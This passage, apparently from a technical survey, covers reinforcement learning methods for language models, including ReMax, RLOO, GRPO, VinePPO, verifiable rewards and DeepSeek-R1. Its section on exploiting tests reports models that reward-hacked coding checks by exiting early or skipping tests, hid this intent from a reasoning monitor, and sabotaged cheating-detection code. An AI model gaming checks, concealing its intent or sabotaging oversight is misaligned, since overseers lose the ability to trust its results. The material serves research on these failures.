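Reinforcement learning may not be needed either. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and mixed in some of the model's own responses to earlier ones. For one 7-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning lowered performance on the earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying the model's own responses, equal to 1% of the earlier data, reduced the drop to 2.3 points. This was a reported 46% improvement over ordinary replay, which reuses stored examples,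 so the drop with ordinary replay must have been just over 4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from replay itself, and using the model's own responses added a smaller but useful amount. Replaying low-scoring responses was worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the responses matters as well as their source.

On-policy training can still cause forgetting. InstructGPT lost some reading and translation skills during PPO, and Zheng and colleagues' Chinese model scored lower on an exam-style test after PPO until they mixed pretraining text into the training data.

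### What sampling costs

In DPO and in the update phase of PPO, a network processes every token of a finished response in one pass. Generating a new response takes one pass per token, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the reward model then has to score the result. PPO also keeps three or four networks in memory. Huang and colleagues name this memory use and response generation as PPO's two main resource demands.

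In their setup, DPO went once through 92,858 pairs, or about 186,000 responses. PPO sampled a million responses and used each one for four updates. Counting repeats, PPO's updates processed more than 20 times as many responses as DPO's, and PPO also had to generate and score its samples. The summaries had at most 53 tokens each. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens per answer needs 20,000 successive passes for each sample, so generation is a much larger part of the work.

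Tang and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence without trying to equalize computation. They showed that fresh samples improve the policy, but a group with a fixed budget might still do better by spending it on a larger model or more labels.

Some developers still choose the cheaper option of training on stored samples. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents, for which online training is costly because each attempt at a task involves many steps. Its developers had a supervised fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and trained the model with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The samples came from the policy as it was just before DPO, the kind of stored data that worked best for Tang's team. Iterative DPO costs more because it repeats the sampling after each round of training. Other methods kept sampling throughout training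 and saved money by removing the value model.

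## 2024: doubts about the value model

Between October 2023 and February 2024, three research groups replaced PPO's value model with baselines that need no training. They argued that the value model required too much memory and computation, that one score per response was too little to train it on, and that a pretrained policy had little need for the noise reduction it offers. In October 2024, a fourth group found that the value model's predictions were inaccurate and that replacing them with more accurate estimates improved training.

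### The cost of a second trained network

Training a network takes much more memory than running it, because the hardware also has to hold gradients and optimizer state for every parameter. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *ReMax* that, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the value model and everything needed to train it took up 46% of the GPU memory, while the reward model, which only has to run, took up 4%.

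They also doubted that language models need a value model. Its predictions are useful when outcomes are slow to arrive, or when the same action can lead to different results. Neither condition applied to the chat models of 2023. A model of up to 7 billion parameters usually finished a response within ten seconds, and adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix. The argument about speed weakened once models began to reason for thousands of tokens.

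Without a value model, the method needs another way to reduce the noise of REINFORCE. In one batch of responses from Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, the scores ran from −14.25 to 7.25. Typical scores for a short story and for a question about a capital city can be far apart, so one baseline for all prompts suits neither. ReMax gives each prompt its own baseline. The policy samples one response, then writes a "greedy" one by always taking the most probable token, and the training subtracts the greedy response's score:

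$$\hat A=R(x,y)-R(x,y_{\text{greedy}}).$$

If the sampled response scores 2.0 and the greedy one scores 1.5, every token of the sampled response has an advantage of 0.5. The greedy response does not depend on which response the policy samples, so subtracting its score does not change the expected update. The method requires generating one extra response per prompt.

On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain REINFORCE had noisy gradients and earned poor rewards, and the greedy baseline fixed both problems. With Llama-2-7B, ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO and fitted on GPUs where PPO had to move some of its data to slower memory. A version of Mistral-7B trained with ReMax won 94.78% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a record for open models of that size. Li and colleagues suggest that ReMax may have matched or beaten PPO because it is easier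 to tune, so these results don't show that a greedy baseline is better than a value model.

### Less noise than in robot control

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that noise was a smaller problem than researchers had assumed. Their reason was that a pretrained language model already gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each position, whereas a robot controller starts from random parameters. The team, mostly at Cohere, tested this by running PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with four values of $\lambda$. Reward was highest at 1 and fell at each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0). At $\lambda=1$ the value model serves only as a baseline. Lower values also use its predictions at later positions, and this did more harm than good. Switching off clipping made no meaningful difference, since clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss.

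They went on to treat the whole response as a single action, because only a finished response gets a score from the reward model. Their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the expected update correct.

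GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with reference responses, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models were Llama and Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

| | Summaries (Pythia) | Chat (Pythia) | Chat (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a value model as baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
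| REINFORCE with the average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO in every column, but the value model was not the main cause of PPO's losses. The method in the second row, which still trains a value model and drops only bootstrapping and clipping, scored 20 points higher than PPO on the Llama model. Replacing the value model with a simple average added only 3 more. The value model did little harm as a baseline, but it also brought no benefit that would justify training it.

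The Llama result probably exaggerates PPO's weakness. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not study overoptimization or check GPT-4's judgments against people's.

### GRPO

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at DeepSeek. The company later used the method for DeepSeek-R1. They wanted to save memory and computation, and they noted that it is hard to train a value model to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. They also thought that comparing responses within a group suited the reward model, which itself learns from comparisons between responses to the same question.

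The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

It then maximizes PPO's clipped objective with this advantage at every token:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\Big],$$

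$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The penalty $D$ uses the two models' probabilities for the sampled token, and its average over the policy's own samples equals the KL divergence. Unlike PPO's usual KL penalty, $D$ is nonnegative for every token, and because it isn't part of the advantage, it doesn't affect the comparison between responses.

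The training used about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy on a Chinese test outside the reinforcement learning data also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. The policy had become more consistent. The majority answer among several attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. Clipping could not have contributed to these gains, because training took only one gradient step per batch, and every probability ratio is still 1 at that step.

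Shao and colleagues did not run PPO for comparison, so their results don't show what the value model would have added. On a smaller model, GRPO did better than repeated fine-tuning on the policy's own correct responses. It improved further when a reward model scored each reasoning step. This gave different parts of a response different advantages, so more detailed credit was useful even in the experiments that made GRPO well known.

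### One success in four

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average of the other three rewards from its own reward. The correct answer's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer's advantage is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

GRPO subtracts the average of all four rewards, 0.25, which leaves 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$, and dividing by it gives:

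| | Reward | RLOO advantage of every token | GRPO advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Responses 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, its advantages are $(G-1)/G$ times RLOO's, where $G$ is the number of responses per prompt. With four responses, the factor is three quarters. Including a response's own reward in the average therefore only shrinks the update slightly.

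If the second response is the faulty pencil solution, RLOO gives its correct multiplication and its wrong sum the same advantage, −0.33. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token wrong answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may help explain why responses grow longer during GRPO training, and finds similar length biases in several open-source PPO implementations.

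If all four responses fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the update contains no information about the task. (In GRPO the formula becomes 0/0, and the software either treats the result as zero or discards the group.) If a value model had predicted a 60% chance of success, four failures would have been worse than expected, and the update would have lowered the probability of all four responses.

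Such groups are common when rewards are either right or wrong. A policy that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts contributed to GRPO training with groups of eight. Easy prompts contributed in an average of 5.26 steps per run, and the hardest in 2.14.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standard deviation also determines how much each question counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the resulting imbalance a difficulty bias. Let $p$ be the share of correct responses in a group, $g_+$ the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses, and $g_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the group's update is

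$$p(1-p)\,(g_+-g_-)\quad\text{without the division},\qquad \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_+-g_-)\quad\text{with it}.$$

The second factor is the standard deviation, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses to describe the size of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of a question with one correct response in eight from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split question. This shifts weight towards very hard and very easy questions, so training no longer follows the gradient of the average success rate.

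Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify meaningless differences between a learned reward model's scores. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give exactly the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable. But the spread of scores can differ between prompts, and dividing stops the prompts with the widest spread from dominating the batch.

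The simplest remedy, a variant named Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Two small experiments support this change. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing generally lowered final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), omitting the division raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 0.06.

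However, the division's effect can differ only modestly with prompt difficulty. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, the division multiplied the advantages by 2.84 on average for the hardest prompts that contributed and by 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. Hard and easy prompts differed far more in how often they produced mixed results.

Another distortion remains without the division. If a policy solves a question 10% of the time, groups of four answers with mixed results have an average success rate of 29%, because groups with no success drop out, so the baseline in the remaining groups is too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. For plain RLOO, the dropped groups would have added zero to the update, so the total over all groups is still correct on average.

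### Measuring values by sampling

Methods that give every token the same advantage work well, which could mean that detailed credit assignment matters little for language models. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that PPO's value model was so inaccurate that removing it did not hurt performance. To test this, they kept the rest of PPO and replaced the value model with Monte Carlo estimates, which are averages over fresh samples. The idea comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO.

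1. The policy writes a response, and the software splits it into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
2. At the start of each step, the software feeds the prefix back to the policy, which writes $K$ new endings. The default is nine.
3. The average reward of these endings is the estimated value of the prefix, $\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_k R_k$.
4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. For the last step, the response's actual reward takes the place of the value after it.

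The extra endings are used only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them. In the pencil example, five of nine endings from the prompt might succeed, and eight of nine after the correct multiplication. The multiplication then gets an advantage of 0.89 − 0.56 = +0.33. The wrong sum ends the response with a reward of 0, so its advantage is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.

These estimates are correct on average for any $K$, but noisy. With nine endings and a true value of 0.5, the typical error is 0.17. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find $g(4)$ from a formula for $g(f(x))$. It set out to compute $f(4)$ when it needed the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$, and that step received −0.6. In another, two routine steps in adding fractions received −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained an error or an insight. Chance alone can produce swings of that size with nine endings.

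### How PPO's value model performed

Kazemnejad and colleagues then measured the value model's errors. They sampled 256 endings from each prefix and treated the average reward as the true value, with a typical error of 0.03 or less. The policy was DeepSeekMath 7B, trained on MATH problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The value model often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached about 65% late in training. For the Monte Carlo estimates, the share was 70–90%. Many of these accurate estimates must be for prefixes where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, since the average of nine samples can't be within 0.05 of 0.5.

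In a second test, closer to what credit assignment requires, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the value model gave its highest prediction to the best one. Guessing would succeed one time in five, and the value model did hardly better for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response. The researchers suspected that early steps resemble the training data, so the value model can rely on memory there, while later steps vary more.

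A standard check had not revealed this problem. Explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a well-trained value model. A network can score well on this measure by recognizing which problems are hard, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one. Researchers examined this weakness more closely in 2026.

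These measurements suggest a different reason why $\lambda=1$ works best. Ahmadian's team had concluded that there was little noise left to reduce. The VinePPO team also found $\lambda=1$ best for PPO, but a value model that ranks next steps almost at random would produce the same result, because any lower $\lambda$ brings the model's errors into the advantages.

### What better estimates gained, and what they cost

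VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K, with both policies tested, DeepSeekMath 7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder benchmark. It also did better on new problems at the same training accuracy. The comparison favored PPO, because the team tuned the settings extensively for PPO and reused them unchanged for VinePPO. For RLOO and GRPO, the team started from the same settings and tuned only the KL penalty further.

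The experiment changed both the accuracy of the values and how much of the response each advantage covers. At $\lambda=1$, PPO's advantage for a token includes everything that happens later in the response, whereas VinePPO's covers only the current step. The gains therefore come from accurate values and the narrower credit they make possible. They support the case for detailed credit in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin an answer, but they don't contradict the RLOO results, which come from summaries and short chat replies scored by a reward model.

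Sampling the extra endings made each training step slower, but VinePPO needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Average time per step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

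The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller one, taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would make training about 1.9 times faster, so the reported factor of 3.0 may reflect step times that varied during training. VinePPO also avoided the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7-billion-parameter value model and its optimizer need. In tests on the smaller model with one, three and nine endings per prefix, more endings gave higher accuracy and faster progress overall, even though each step took longer.

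All of these responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the number of tokens that must be sampled grows quickly with response length. If a step takes 50 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens has 20 steps. Sampling nine endings from each step, with an average length of about 500 tokens, adds 90,000 tokens. A response of 20,000 tokens has 400 steps and endings that average about 10,000 tokens, so sampling adds 36 million tokens. A value model makes a prediction at every token in a single pass over the finished response.

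## 2022–2026: rewards from checking answers

The VinePPO experiments needed no reward model, because a program compared each final answer with the known one and scored it 1 or 0. Researchers had trained code models on scores of this kind, now called verifiable rewards, since 2022. These rewards avoid some weaknesses of reward models, because a confident tone or a copied sentence doesn't affect whether the final answer matches. But they only work for tasks with checkable answers, and the checking programs also make mistakes.

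### The same update with a different score

PPO needs one number $R$ for each response. In RLHF, $R$ is the reward model's score. With a checker, $R$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In both cases, PPO adds $R$ to the last token's reward and applies the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, at every token. The value predictions, advantages, probability ratio and clipping also work the same way in both cases.

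*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It lists the same PPO discount factor (1), $\lambda$ (0.95) and clipping range (0.2) for both kinds of reward. The runs with a checker sampled a third as many responses and used each batch for four updates instead of one.

The two kinds of score differ in what they encourage the policy to do. A reward model gives every response its own score, so the policy can nearly always find a slightly higher one. A checker gives all correct responses the same score. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$, which is now the same factor for every correct response. It therefore keeps the reference model's preferences among correct responses and only takes probability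 away from wrong ones. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the ideal policy does so with probability

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{\alpha/\beta}}{p\,e^{\alpha/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $p=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, $p^*$ is 45%. As the penalty coefficient $\beta$ approaches 0, $p^*$ approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches $\log(1/p)$, which is 2.3 nats for a question the reference model solves 10% of the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. Drift beyond that point doesn't increase the reward. In principle, then, a policy trained with an accurate checker needs a weaker penalty than one trained with a reward model. A policy trained with PPO may still drift much further than necessary, because nothing forces it to improve with the least possible drift.

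A checker also removes the need to collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them and keep that model in GPU memory. It still takes time to run, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says checks on code and answers were slow enough that DeepSeek ran them in parallel with other parts of the training loop. Somebody also has to supply questions with known answers, or programs that can recognize a good response. These programs can match answers or run software tests, and Yang and colleagues also mention ones that check the format against a text pattern or compare a program's structure with that of a reference solution.

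### Unit tests as a reward for code

Programming was a natural place to start because programmers already write unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a 770-million-parameter model at Salesforce on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with about 21 tests each. A program that did not compile scored −1, one that crashed scored −0.6, one that failed a test scored −0.3, and one that passed every test scored 1.

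CodeRL used REINFORCE rather than PPO, and subtracted the score of a greedy response from each sampled program's score, as ReMax did a year later. A program that fails a test can therefore get a positive weight. If the greedy program doesn't compile, the difference is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7, and the update makes the failing program more likely. This lets a weak model learn from a problem before it can solve it.

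A second network, which the paper calls a critic, learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. Its prediction at each token determined how much that token counted in the update. Unlike a PPO value model, which predicts future reward from a prefix, this critic estimated how strongly each token indicated the outcome the tests had already shown.

The gains were small. The supervised model solved 2.00% of the 5,000 test problems in one attempt. Reinforcement learning alone lowered this to 1.64%, and more supervised training alone lowered it to 1.50%, but combining the two raised it to 2.20%, ten more problems. With equal weights for all tokens, the combined method reached only 1.62%, which is below the supervised model's original score. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions.

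Rewards based on tests also don't distinguish between programs that pass. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) gives the example of two differently written programs for Fibonacci numbers that both earn the full reward. It suggests that a critic might learn to prefer the better one, but calls this hypothetical.

### PPO with answer matching

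In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (2024) applied PPO to school mathematics. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, usually for two passes over the data, and then trained it with PPO on the same questions. The reward was 1 for the correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong numerical answer, and 0 if the software found no answer.

They compared this with two forms of self-training, in which the model imitates its own correct solutions. The offline form samples them once, and the online form samples new ones throughout training. The results for CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, are percentages of correct answers. Solutions came either in words or as short Python programs:

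| | GSM8K, in words | GSM8K, as programs | Three test sets, in words | Three test sets, as programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.6 | 63.7 | 52.6 | 68.0 |
| Offline self-training | 45.1 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 |
| Online self-training | 44.7 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 71.4 |
| PPO with answer matching | 53.3 | 75.3 | 59.3 | 75.4 |

Online self-training also learned from fresh samples, but it discarded the wrong answers and did clearly worse. Luong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers provide important guidance. However, online self-training also lacked a KL penalty, which may explain part of the gap. With Galactica, another model of similar size, the two methods were almost equal when solutions were in words (55.5% and 55.9% on average).

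When the researchers removed the KL penalty, accuracy fell to zero, even though the answer matching worked as before. A correct reward alone doesn't keep a policy stable through many noisy updates.

### Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* used verifiable rewards as the last stage of training for general chat models, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its developers had also tried PPO with a reward model. PPO took about 14 times as much machine time as DPO and, with little tuning, scored slightly lower, so they used DPO to train on preferences and kept PPO mainly for checkable tasks. The final stage used about 15,000 mathematics questions and 15,000 instructions with a constraint that a program can test, as in IFEval, a benchmark for following exact instructions. A correct response earned 10 points.

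| | 8B before PPO | 8B after PPO | 70B before PPO | 70B after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety tests | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

PPO improved the skills it trained but had little effect on other skills. Some runs with the smaller model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, though the resulting models tended to do worse on other tests.

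When the developers added a reward model's score to the checker's, the results became noisier and GSM8K accuracy fell. However, starting the value model from a reward model led to better scores than starting it from the DPO model, which suggests that the value model's quality mattered in these runs.

They also observed overoptimization. With weaker KL penalties, the policy drifted further and its average score over all tests usually fell. On mathematics, the extra drift did not reliably increase the reward, as expected when every correct answer scores the same. Even if the checker judged every answer correctly, the policy could lose other skills, because the reward covered only part of what the developers wanted.

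### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used the same kind of reward to train its experimental model R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. Each GRPO training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format.

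Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting over several responses. The responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at \$202,000, not counting the cost of the pretrained model.

DeepSeek had trained its earlier mathematics model with a learned reward model, but it decided against one for R1's reasoning tasks. It said such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

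R1 itself, the model DeepSeek built for users, had further training in which reward models judged helpfulness and safety. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek therefore used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Even this limited use seems to have helped. During the final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while mathematics and code improved only slightly. The chat results call for some caution because one language model judged the test and another labeled the reward model's training data, and the two models may share some preferences.

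Training with a checker can also worsen qualities that the checker doesn't measure. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, since neither of its rewards measured readability. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

DeepSeek also loosened both of PPO's usual limits. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the current policy became the new reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement. In R1's first stage, the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ was 10, which let a good token's probability rise elevenfold before its gradient disappeared. DeepSeek found that lower values removed the gradient from too many tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project that used PPO, dropped the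 KL penalty. ReFT collapsed without the penalty, so removing it is not always safe, and the experiments differ in too many ways to identify why Open-Reasoner-Zero could train without it.

The method was hard to apply to tasks whose answers are difficult to check. R1's reasoning data covered mathematics, code, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and it says a dependable reward is hard to construct for writing.

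### How a checker gets answers wrong

A typical mathematics checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it by removing units and converting it to a standard form, and compares it with the known answer. *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the response as the answer to a GSM8K question. For the earlier problem of three boxes of 12 pencils plus 5 loose ones, where the answer is 41, such a checker would work as follows:

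| End of the response | Extracted | Normalized | Verdict | Correct verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "36 + 5 = 41, so there are 41.0 pencils." | 41.0 | 41 | right | yes |
| "36 + 5 = 42, so there are 42 pencils." | 42 | 42 | wrong | yes |
| "There are 41 pencils, and 5 of them are loose." | 5 | 5 | wrong | no, a false negative |
| "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 + 3 = 41." | 41 | 41 | right | no, a false positive for the reasoning |

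False negatives can be common. The Tulu developers found that models often gave their MATH answers in the wrong format. They added two more ways to find the answer, and some reported scores rose by up to 10 points. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average across several mathematics datasets, mostly because the answers took an unexpected form.

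Errors that strike at random do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a checker rejects a fraction $f_n$ of correct answers and accepts a fraction $f_p$ of wrong ones, regardless of what else is in the response. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=f_p+(1-f_n-f_p)\,c.$$

The constant $f_p$ has no effect on the expected policy gradient, and the remaining factor only shrinks it. With 14% false negatives and no false positives, the average update is 14% smaller but still points in the right direction. The serious errors depend on something the policy can change. For example, if a checker accepts wrong programs that print a certain message, the policy can learn to print that message. The policy also learns to put its answers in a box if the checker accepts only boxed answers, but this is harmless.

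Checking code has similar problems. Le and colleagues found that many more programs passed the few example tests in a problem's description than passed the full set of hidden tests. DeepSeek made its own tests for thousands of competition problems whose original tests were not public. It had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept tests that caught known incorrect solutions. Such tests catch the kinds of mistakes people have already made, but a policy in training may make others.

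### Exploiting the tests

Luong and colleagues found that rewards based on rules could reinforce faulty reasoning on multiple-choice questions, although some researchers had expected such rewards to be hard to game. One question asked for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 centimetres. The correct area is half the product, 198, which was option C. The model multiplied wrongly and got 172, which was not among the options, but answered C anyway. It received the full reward, and the update reinforced the faulty multiplication along with the lucky choice.

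On multiple-choice questions with five options, guessing earns the reward 20% of the time. When Galactica wrote its solutions in words, PPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning nearly disappeared on these questions (58.13% against 58.07%). When the researchers removed the options and asked for a number, PPO led by about five points.

More capable models can interfere with the tests that check their answers, which takes more skill than guessing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that learned two ways to do this while training on coding tasks. It ended the program early with a code that signals success, or raised an exception that makes the software skip the tests. Both tricks worked on many tasks, so training reinforced them widely. The model often stated its plan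 in its written reasoning, and a second model that read this reasoning could detect the cheating. When the researchers penalized the model for such statements, it kept cheating but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

For the Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour in unrelated tests worsened at about the same time. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

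Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but some of the bad behaviour persisted on longer tasks with tools. Changing the training prompt to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting worked better, reducing the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. The researchers think the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. Because they supplied information about the exploits and chose vulnerable tasks, the study shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

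### New ability or better selection

A model can become more accurate by solving new problems or by more reliably solving problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves question A 30% of the time and question B 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate on A to 95% but lowers its rate on B to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%, but with 256 attempts, the original model solves both questions almost every time, while the trained model solves only A.

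Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, code and questions about images, before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. PPO, GRPO and four related algorithms produced similar results, so the choice of baseline was not the cause.

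Earlier results partly fit this account. GRPO's first use at DeepSeek improved majority answers but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. In the ReFT experiments, PPO beat supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K by 9.7 points when each model wrote a single solution in words. The lead shrank to 3.1 points when a separate model picked the best of 100 solutions from each, so the fine-tuned model could already solve many of the problems it missed with one attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of its success to potential already present in the pretrained model. CodeRL's results point the other way, since its advantage on the hardest problems grew as the number of attempts rose to 200, but CodeRL also trained on reference programs throughout.

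Two replies dispute the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Wen's team counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts on the contest problems they tested. Yue's team had checked some reasoning by hand and found valid solutions even for hard questions, so lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result.

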